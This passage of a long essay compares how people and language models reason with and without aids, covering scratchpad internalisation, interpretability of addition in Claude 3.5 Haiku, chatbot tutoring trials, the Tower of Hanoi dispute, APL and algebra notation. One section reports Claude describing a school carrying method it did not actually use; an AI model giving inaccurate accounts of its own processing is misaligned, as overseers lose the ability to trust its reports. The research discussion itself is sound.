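The full working for nine-digit numbers had taken 246 tokens, and the model was 11 times faster without it. Deleting eight tokens in each pass through the training data worked better than deleting 16, and deleting from the front of the working worked better than deleting from the end. The effect of pace may help explain why Nye and colleagues found no lasting benefit when they took a model that had learned with a scratchpad and simply trained it to answer directly, although their tasks and models were different.

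With 11-digit numbers, however, the model could not internalise all the steps, though it was still right more than 70% of the time when it kept some of them. Word problems from primary school mathematics were harder to internalise than multiplication. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of them with written steps, 51% after the steps were removed and 38% if it had never trained on steps. For another model, Phi-3, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so it kept almost none of the gain from written steps.

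*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* examined the internals of a two-layer network that had learned four-digit multiplication by the same gradual method. That network got every test product right, while one of the same size trained only on answers got less than 1% right. The answer-only network soon learned the product's leftmost digit and two rightmost digits, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, which depend on many pairs of digits. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

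The successful network did much of the calculation in parallel instead of reproducing the written steps internally, whereas a person imagining an abacus still moves the beads in roughly the order they learned. The network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones it needed for the next digit of the answer. To find the hundreds digit, it needed three products and any carry from the tens. It represented the ten digits as the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

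In the same study, a network trained without written working learned to multiply perfectly when given the extra task of predicting the running total at each digit. Written steps therefore seem to help in training by guiding the network towards useful intermediate results, which a different training task can also do.

These networks work without written steps, except that the answer itself serves as a little scratch paper. They write it from right to left and can read each digit they have already written. The two-layer network also stored some of its products at the positions of earlier answer digits.

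A skill learned this way may also cover less than the written method does. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of a single length at a time. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* describes a harder test, in which networks trained on single steps of binary multiplication, laid out on a grid with numbers of up to six digits, had to multiply longer numbers. Its 321-parameter network, which applies one small rule repeatedly, multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. Transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger numbers. An abacus user who runs out of mental columns can go back to real beads and use the same moves on a longer number.

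Models have since become much better at answering at once without this special training. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right when it had to answer at once. Qwen3.5-397B, which Baherwani and colleagues tested in 2026, got 90.6%. The prompts differed, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

Models are still improving more slowly without written steps than with them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can take a person before models that answer immediately usually fail at it. This length doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Earlier measurements found that it doubled every 182 days for models doing software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research explains the gap by saying that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The comparison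 is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and some questions in the newer set test factual recall.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers built a simplified version of the network whose parts are easier to interpret, followed its activity from question to answer, and tested their account by altering parts of the original network.

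They found two main routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, much as a person recalls an entry in an addition table. The network combines the two results to produce 95. None of this resembles the moves on the soroban, and the network doesn't carry a 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method: add the ones to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method works, but the network had used a different one. The explanation probably didn't match because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, while its own method developed separately as training improved its answers.

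People's accounts of their mental arithmetic can also be wrong. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, gave eight-year-olds problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children found the shortcut before they could report it. They began to answer too fast to have added and subtracted, but for a while they still said they had done both.

So a wrong description of a method doesn't set models apart from people. But people's reports are sometimes right in ways that experimenters can check. Mental abacus users say that they move beads, and hand movements do interfere with their calculations. Claude's report failed a similar check. Such checks matter more than how fluent a report is, because either a child or a model could have learned to describe the school method from a textbook.

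### When the aid leaves the user weaker

Practising with an aid doesn't always build a skill that remains when the aid is removed. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In several mathematics lessons, some students practised with their books and notes, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version of the chatbot that gave teacher-written hints and was instructed not to give the answer. All of them then took an exam without aids.

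During practice, the plain chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. Students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the book group. Many users of the plain chatbot had simply asked it for the answers.

The abacus trial and the chatbot trial had opposite results, although both took away the aid in much the same way. One plausible reason is that the abacus beads only hold the number. The child has to make every move and so practises the arithmetic, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. This comparison can only suggest the cause, because the experiments also differed in length and in the age of the students, and the abacus teachers were deliberately training children to manage without the beads.

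Research on cognitive offloading, or using something outside the head to reduce mental effort, suggests the same. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had people copy patterns on a screen. When it was easy to look back at the original, people looked more often and copied faster, but remembered less of the pattern afterwards. The loss almost disappeared when people who had to rely on looking back knew a memory test was coming. The effect of an aid seems to depend on the person's goal as well as on the aid itself.

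Those experiments concern things people never learned, but established skills may also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

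A language model cannot lose a skill in this way while it is in use, because its weights stay fixed.

### What the test can locate

This makes the removal test easier to interpret for a model than for a person. An experimenter can run the same weights with and without a scratchpad and attribute the difference to the scratchpad, provided that nothing else in the prompt changes and no hidden reasoning takes place. A person changes over three years of using an abacus, so the experimenter needs a control group to estimate what that person would have been like without it.

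A good score after the tool or written steps are removed shows that the person or network can now do that task alone, though it doesn't show much about where the ability came from. The network that multiplies nine-digit numbers writes no steps in its final form, but it could not have learned the task from answers alone. Similarly, a child can calculate on imaginary beads only because people built real abacuses.

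Bad scores are harder to interpret. Someone who fails without an aid may lack the skill, or may have it but lack the memory to use it. The Pirahã speakers who failed with the cup could make exact matches when the spools were in a row in front of them. The way the experimenter removes the aid can also lower the score, so the Boston researchers needed a second distraction to compare with the first.

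The test also does not settle whether an aid was part of the thinking while it was in use. Suppose someone multiplies correctly on paper and fails without it. Defenders of extended cognition and defenders of embedded cognition would both predict this drop in the score, but the former would say that the paper was part of the thinking system, and the latter that the system only relied on it.

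## The Tower of Hanoi with and without aids

The experiments so far mostly gave people and models different tasks, but psychologists and AI researchers have both used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In 2025, AI researchers argued over whether a fair test on it should let models use tools.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, which start on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg. On each turn, the player moves the top disk from one pile to another peg, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.

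### Why ten disks take 1,023 moves

To move three disks from peg A to peg C, a player moves the two smaller disks to B, moves the largest to C, and moves the two smaller disks on top of it. Moving two disks works the same way, with only one smaller disk to clear first. The full solution has seven moves. Disk 1 is the smallest, and each peg's disks appear from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
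|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | A | C | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A | B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C | B | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | A | C | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B | A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B | C | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A | C | | | 3, 2, 1 |

A method is recursive if it solves a problem by solving smaller versions of the same problem. Let *T*(*n*) be the fewest moves that *n* disks need. The largest disk can move only when the other *n* − 1 disks are all together on one other peg. Getting them there takes at least *T*(*n* − 1) moves, moving the largest disk takes at least one, and putting the others back on top takes at least *T*(*n* − 1) more. The recursive method uses exactly that many, so

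*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *T*(1) = 1.

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and twenty need 1,048,575.

A player can also solve the puzzle without planning. On moves 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the table, disk 1 goes to C, B, A and C, always in the same direction round the pegs. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. With an even number of disks, disk 1 goes round the other way. A player who knows this rule and can see the disks only needs to remember the direction and whether disk 1 has just moved.

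### Rules in the head and rules in the objects

In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) studied how much the puzzle's difficulty depends on its objects. They told 18 students in San Diego a story about a waitress who had to rearrange an order according to a strange ritual, and each student solved three versions. All three reversed the usual rule, so larger objects went on top of smaller ones, but this doesn't change the puzzle's structure.

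With oranges on plates, the students had to remember three rules: move one orange at a time, take only the largest from a plate, and put it only where it will be the largest. Rings on poles enforced one of these rules, because nobody can take a ring from under another one. Stacked cups full of coffee enforced a second rule as well, because putting a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee. The instructions gave only the rules that the objects did not enforce. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, had already published the averages:

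| Objects | Rules to remember | Time | Moves (fewest possible: 7) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Every error broke a rule that the students had to remember, so the few errors with the coffee cups must have come from moving more than one cup at a time. The difference between the rings and the cups could be due to chance, but the difference between the oranges and the cups probably isn't.

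Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons for the effect. A student can check a physical rule by looking, which leaves more memory free for planning. The cups may also have made the strategy easier to see, because the smallest cup clearly has to reach its place first. Students followed this strategy in 16 of 18 games with the cups, 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings. Afterwards, few could state the rules that the cups had enforced. They had obeyed them perfectly without thinking of them as rules, much as Rumelhart and colleagues said people do when they follow the layout of a written sum.

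According to Zhang and Norman, the cups make the puzzle easier for the person and the objects taken together, but for the person alone they change the task into one with a single rule to remember.

How the objects show the state of the puzzle also matters. In another of their experiments, 36 students who had to remember all the rules were faster and made fewer errors when an object's location showed its state than when its size or colour did. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who moved objects on a screen took half as long on a difficult variant of the three-disk puzzle as people who used paper and pencil.

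### People and taller towers

All of these experiments used three disks, which can be arranged in only 27 ways. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the shortest solution and, for a player who uses the recursive method, adds another unfinished goal to remember. With ten disks, the player has to move nine to free the tenth, eight to free the ninth, and so on. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, studied working-memory demands as a source of difficulty in different versions of the puzzle.

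In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus remarks that people who master the puzzle develop more robust solutions than neural networks do. This is plausible for someone with real disks who knows the alternating rule. At two seconds a move, they could finish ten disks in about 34 minutes, and they could see the current position on the pegs. Listing the 1,023 moves without disks would be much harder, and none of these experiments measured how far people get.

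### Apple's test

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave a task of this second kind to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They chose puzzles because they could increase the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a program. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used puzzles about swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks.

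"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its plain counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also recorded scores for OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had no tools and had to list every move. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

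On the easiest puzzles, the plain models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

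Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that the models have trouble executing exact steps, as well as finding them.

Critics replied that the algorithm is so well known that the models had probably already memorised it, in which case the prompt added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues answered that providing an algorithm did not help with the less familiar checkers puzzle either. This answer is weak because the checkers algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so the model still had to find the solution. But if the models did know the Tower algorithm, the experiment shows that knowing it was not enough for them to carry it out.

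### Long answers and small slips

Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. One objection is that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disk solution needs roughly 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution goes over the limit at more than 80,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came several disks earlier, but suggests that models chose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

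In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that models usually went wrong long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first illegal move came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at about seven or eight disks, even though no answers were cut short. Output limits therefore explain little of the collapse.

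Lawsen was right that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The original test had marked models down for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but pointed out that models mostly failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. The correction does not affect the Tower results.

A better explanation for the Tower results is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the tower. It will solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. The model is equally accurate at every move, but its performance appears to collapse as the tower grows. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disk labels shuffled, which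 prevented them from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one source of such errors. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable one, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Random choice is therefore not the main cause, but a network can still give the wrong token the highest probability. They also call it inconsistent that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. Random slips would produce some such variation.

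Whether one slip in every hundred moves counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on what we mean by that phrase. A person who slipped that often could still fully understand the puzzle, and with real disks in front of them, they would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short Lua program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely.

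Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data, and that tools raise scores without improving reasoning. They compared the situation to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand so that the teacher, who already knows the answers, can see whether they understand the method. *From Proof to Program* (2025) gives this view some support. Access to a code interpreter raised models' final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but their written reasoning became shallower.

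When a model writes the program, it only has to state the method, and an active tool then carries out the moves. Listing the moves requires the model to do both. Lawsen's result is therefore good evidence that the models knew the method, but it cannot show that they could follow it for 32,767 moves.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, reran Apple's puzzles with a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. They tested three reasoning models and their plain counterparts. They found that, with these aids, the reasoning models did better at every level of difficulty, including those where Apple had found no advantage. An unaided test can therefore give a poor idea of which model will do better with aids.

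### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a model solve 20 disks without writing a program. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and called it separately for every move. Each call contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

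At each step, the harness collected at least three answers and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any rival. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. If an answer is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, voting gives a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. A run of more than a million steps would almost certainly fail without voting, but has about a 99.9% chance of success with it. These figures assume that errors are independent, which was not quite true, and one difficult step took 18 rounds. The system still completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

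The arrangement is much like that of Turing's forgetful clerk. As Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the model's error rate on a single step stayed nearly the same, which supports the view that slips caused much of the collapse. But the harness ran the loop, passed on the position and counted the votes, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They say they wanted to test execution separately from insight, not simply to get the solution, which ordinary code can do.

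### Models in 2026

Studies from early 2026 still found that models without tools did worse on long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and reports that performance collapses sharply once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the state.

Newer models can probably get further. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly perfect at arithmetic, including sums of up to 1,000 digits, and a sum that long takes about as many consecutive steps as solving the Tower with ten disks. The comparison is rough, because adding a column needs only two digits and a carry, while a move in the Tower depends on all three pegs. With code, the puzzle is too easy to be much of a test for a current model, since models from 2025 could already write the program.

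### A robot with a planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of system that controlled a simulated robot arm in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, with numbered blocks instead of disks and marked areas instead of pegs. One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a command in words into arm movements. The other was a neurosymbolic system that learned the rules from demonstrations, worked out the moves with a classical planning program, and carried them out with small networks. The study is easy to mistake for a test of language models with tools, but it did not test that.

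| Task | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a four-block puzzle or even a complete three-block one. π0 learned from 300 episodes of play, half of them complete three-block games. Training took 34 minutes for the neurosymbolic system and more than a day and a half for π0, which used about 80 times as much energy.

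Marcus thinks the results support neurosymbolic AI. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* quotes Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, comparing models like π0 to language models because both rely on statistical patterns in large training sets.

The results are weaker evidence about planning than the headline figures suggest. In the middle column, π0 received one correct instruction after another and never finished a game. Duggan and colleagues found that it failed mainly because its movements were imprecise. A simple calculation is consistent with this. If π0 succeeds at 87% of single moves, and each move is independent, it should complete seven in a row about 38% of the time, close to the 34% they measured. For the neurosymbolic system, the same calculation gives 93%. So most of the difference on three blocks could come from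 better control of the arm. On four blocks, planning clearly mattered too, because π0 alone tended to start with the moves for three blocks.

A language model with tools decides when to call one, unlike either robot in the study. π0 produces movements and cannot call a planner, while the neurosymbolic system is designed to run its planner every time. The robots also had different training data and movement networks, so the study did not isolate the effect of adding a tool. GPT-5 took part only as a planner working from pictures, and 84% of its plans were optimal while the rest were invalid.

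The study also does not show that a robot needs a planner with explicit symbolic rules. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a robot arm that solved a real four-disk Tower by planning with a learned model of how its actions change the scene.

### The same aids for both sides

The dispute over Apple's paper suggests a rule for comparing people and models: give both the same aids, or give them to neither. For the Tower of Hanoi, the pairs might look like this:

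| Aid | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Says the moves with nothing to look at | Lists the moves with no written working |
| Writing | Works on paper | Writes a chain of thought |
| Objects | Moves real disks | Sends each move to a simulator that shows the new position and refuses illegal moves |
| Active tool | Writes and runs a program | Writes and runs a program |

The reasoning models Apple tested had writing as their only aid. Anyone who thinks a patient person would easily have beaten them is probably imagining that person with real disks, which show the position and make some mistakes impossible. Zhang and Norman's results show how much that can help. Comparing the models with a person who has disks would be unfair, and so would comparing a model that runs Python with a student who works by hand. The rule does allow Apple's test without tools, provided that all test-takers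 work under the same conditions.

The pairs do not match exactly. Even in the top row, the model can read back the moves it has listed, while a person who says them aloud has to remember them. A model has also probably read many solutions to the puzzle, and this prior knowledge is a kind of aid, so an experimenter would have to teach people the method first or disguise the puzzle for both people and models. To match Meyerson and colleagues' voting system, several people would have to answer independently at every move.

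Comparing a person and a model within one row would show how well each performs with the same help. Comparing rows would show how much each aid helps each of them. If real disks and a simulator removed the same kinds of error, this would be some evidence that people and models are organised similarly, at least at a coarse level, but it would not show whether either understands the puzzle.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison with people and models on the Tower of Hanoi. *LEAD* (2026) provides part of a suitable test. It gives models the best strategy and asks them to write both the moves and the resulting positions, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in recording its result. People could fill in the same list on paper.

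## Algebraic and programming notation

Zhang and Norman's students found the Tower of Hanoi easier with coffee cups than with oranges, although the puzzle was the same. The choice of symbols makes a similar difference in arithmetic. An example is multiplying 23 by 14, first in Roman numerals and then in Arabic numerals.

In Roman numerals the problem is XXIII × XIV. It helps to write XIV as XIIII, so that every symbol adds to the total. Each part of one number then multiplies each part of the other:

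| | X | IIII |
|---|---|---|
| **XX** | CC | XXXXXXXX |
| **III** | XXX | IIIIIIIIIIII |

Multiplying 23 by 14 in Roman numerals gives two Cs, eleven Xs and twelve Is. Ten Is become an X and ten Xs become a C, which leaves CCCXXII. In Arabic numerals, 23 × 4 is 92, 23 × 10 is 230, and the total is 322.

The Roman method is not especially hard, and it needs a smaller multiplication table. Leaving out products with I, its seven standard symbols have 21 products to learn, while the digits 2 to 9 have 36. The method becomes harder with larger numbers. To multiply 2,300 by 14, someone using Arabic numerals can multiply 23 by 14 and add two zeros. The Roman calculation requires M × X, and none of the seven symbols stands for ten thousand. The value of an Arabic digit depends on its position, so one table works for numbers of any length. This system needs a zero, because otherwise 203 would look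 like 23.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Romans, who generally calculated with counters on a board and used numerals to record the results. Arabic numerals are also not best for every task. *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (Iverson, 1979) describes a notation that lists how many times each prime number divides a number. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, 12 becomes 2 1 0, because it is 2 × 2 × 3, and 90 becomes 1 2 1. To multiply them, a person adds the lists position by position, which gives 3 3 1, or 1,080. Taking the smaller number in each position gives 1 1 0, so their greatest common divisor is 6. But adding 12 and 90 is awkward in this notation, because the sum, 102, is 2 × 3 × 17, and 17 divides neither number.

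### Iverson's criteria

The Canadian computer scientist Kenneth Iverson created the programming language APL. It began as a notation for writing and teaching, and was used for several years before computers could run it. Iverson thought that mathematical notation was a good tool for thinking but that its meaning varied too much between topics and authors. Programming languages, in his view, were precise, general and executable, but most were poor tools for thinking. With APL, he tried to combine the advantages of both.

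This example adds the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The indented lines are what the user types:

```
      ⍳5
1 2 3 4 5
      +/⍳5
15
```

The symbol ⍳ makes the list, and +/ puts a plus sign between its items and works out the total. Iverson then adds the list to a reversed copy of itself:

```
1 2 3 4 5
5 4 3 2 1
---------
6 6 6 6 6
```

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 5 to the same list in reverse gives five sixes, or 30. This counts every number twice, so the sum of the list must be 15. The same argument works for any whole number N, and gives ((N+1)×N)÷2 as the sum from 1 to N.

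Besides being executable and general, a good notation should, according to Iverson, have five other qualities. The short expression above illustrates most of them:

| Quality | Example in APL |
|---|---|
| It easily expresses things that arise in a problem | `+/⍳5` also counts the atoms in a triangular layer of a crystal with five rows |
| It suggests related ideas | Changing + to × gives `×/⍳5`, which is 120, the factorial of 5 |
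| It keeps detail out of the way | `+/` handles a whole list, so nobody has to write a separate step for each number |
| It is economical | The sum needs no symbol of its own, because two more general ones combine to express it |
| It suits formal proofs | Each line of a proof is an expression that a computer can evaluate to look for mistakes |

Iverson's lecture is an expert's demonstration and includes no experiment on whether people reason better in APL. He hoped that others would work through the same topics in other languages to allow comparison. He also warned that learning a notation is much easier than mastering its implications. For example, the rule for multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) is easy to learn, but understanding what such products are good for takes far longer.

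APL also drops the usual order of operations. Each operation applies to everything on its right, so `2×3+4` gives 14, while school algebra gives 10. Iverson suspected that the school rule arose because it lets mathematicians write expressions such as 5x² + 2x + 3 without brackets. Multiplication comes first only by convention, so people have to learn the rule along with the notation.

### Algebra as trained perception

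If people apply that convention purely as a rule about symbols, the spaces between the symbols should not matter. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested this by asking students whether equations like this one were true for all values of the letters:

```
a+b * c+d  =  c+d * a+b
```

The two sides aren't always equal, because the left means a + (b × c) + d and the right means c + (d × a) + b. But the spacing makes it easy to add first, and then the two sides would match. In other equations, the multiplied letters were close together or the spacing was even throughout. Landy and Goldstone also included equations that had the same answer whichever operation came first. If odd spacing merely distracted people, it should have hurt performance on these too.

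The instructions reminded the students of the correct order, and the computer gave them right-or-wrong feedback after every answer. On equations where the order mattered, the 44 students in the analysis got 93.7% right with helpful spacing and about 55% with misleading spacing, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. All but one of the students did better with helpful spacing on these equations. Where the order made no difference, the gap was only 2 points.

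Close spacing might simply have reminded students of brackets, so in another experiment Landy and Goldstone replaced the single letters with short expressions in brackets, some of which had similar shapes, such as (8/m) and (2/q). Students were more accurate when the similar shapes were separated by a multiplication sign than by a plus sign. The effect was smaller, but resemblance to brackets can't easily explain it. Students seemed to treat visual groups as mathematical groups.

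This habit usually works because people tend to leave less space around multiplication signs than plus signs when they write. The habit also affects learning. In *How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system*, people learned two invented operations and had to work out which to perform first. They were more likely to succeed, and succeeded sooner, when the spacing matched the correct order. *Spatial biases in arithmetic*, a preregistered study of 201 adults, conceptually replicated a later version of the spacing experiment.

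These results fit the 1986 account of written multiplication, in which people see what to do next instead of deducing it. In *Formal notations are diagrams*, Landy and Goldstone describe precise formal reasoning as a skill found only in people trained in symbolic notation. But the spacing experiments don't show that people rely on perception alone. The students knew the rule and nearly always got the right answer when the layout helped. Someone who thinks people reason with symbols in their heads could say that bad spacing makes them copy the wrong formula into their heads, where they then reason about it correctly. Landy and Goldstone accept that a rule-based theory could accommodate their results, but point out that it would not have predicted them.

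### The case for an inner language

The rival view is that people can learn algebra because they already think in something like it. To understand a − b, a person has to identify its parts, see what role each one plays, and be ready to put other things in the same roles. According to the language of thought hypothesis, people can do this because their thoughts are already built from reusable parts, so they only have to match a new notation to those parts.

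Fodor and Pylyshyn supported this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) by contrasting native speakers with tourists who use a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that, likewise, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is expected if both thoughts are arrangements of the same parts, but needs further explanation if each is a separate pattern in a network.

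Fodor and Pylyshyn also give paper a smaller role than Rumelhart and colleagues do. A person with a pencil can often handle longer sentences, but they take this to show that paper relieves memory and attention without changing the person's knowledge of the language. They compare it to giving a Turing machine more tape. They object that networks can gain memory only by gaining units, which changes how they compute. That was a fair complaint about the networks of 1988, but a modern language model can add thousands of tokens of intermediate work without changing its weights.

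Gary Marcus made a related argument about variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to anything. His paper *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) describes a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. It failed to copy odd numbers, while people readily see that the rule is to repeat the input. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), by Marcus and colleagues, reports that babies who had heard syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" could tell new syllables in that pattern from new syllables in a different one. If the babies were using variables, they could do so before any training in notation. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks, disputed that interpretation and offered network explanations of the result.

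In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described a network that they believed met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained it on many small artificial languages, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. Given a few examples from a new language, the network had to interpret new combinations of its words.

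Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network on 100 randomly generated phrases, varying which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51 phrases, always wrong on 25 and inconsistent on the rest. It had been trained on operations whose results were two to eight discs long, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or only once. Repeating a disc once is much the same copying task that Marcus's network failed. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without any results four discs long, those networks could not reliably handle that length.

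Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but they did not test any. They also object that good performance alone doesn't provide the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. Suppose a language had only four sentences and a machine stored them in a list. The machine would handle all four correctly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three.

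### The connectionist answer

Lampinen disputes the premise that human thought is so regular, replying that adults often fail to follow a systematic pattern they have just learned. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen adds that professional mathematicians publish faulty proofs, which would be surprising if they reasoned with a built-in system that applies rules exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that a perfectly systematic ability can still produce mistakes when memory or attention runs out. This defence is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test, because a defender can blame any human error on something other than the inner language.

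Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks now combine ideas and produce new sentences about as well as people do on the same tests. They suggest that symbol systems describe the problems a mind must solve, while networks better explain how it solves them. For example, a grammar can define which sentences are correct without being what a speaker's brain uses to produce them. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) supports this with four experiments in which language models matched how people learn logical rules better than symbolic models with built-in logic did.

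This answer has two weaknesses. Language models learn from trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people need 10 million to 100 million. Models also learn from text, code and mathematics that people produced with grammar and notation. Their success shows that a network can learn systematic habits from systematic material, but it doesn't explain where the first systematic material came from.

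Piccinini takes a middle position in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. He argues that some human thoughts are structured like sentences, but that the brain lacks the digital machinery that Fodor's version of the language of thought hypothesis requires. On his account, the brain processes these thoughts non-digitally, in a way that depends on their structure and on much else.

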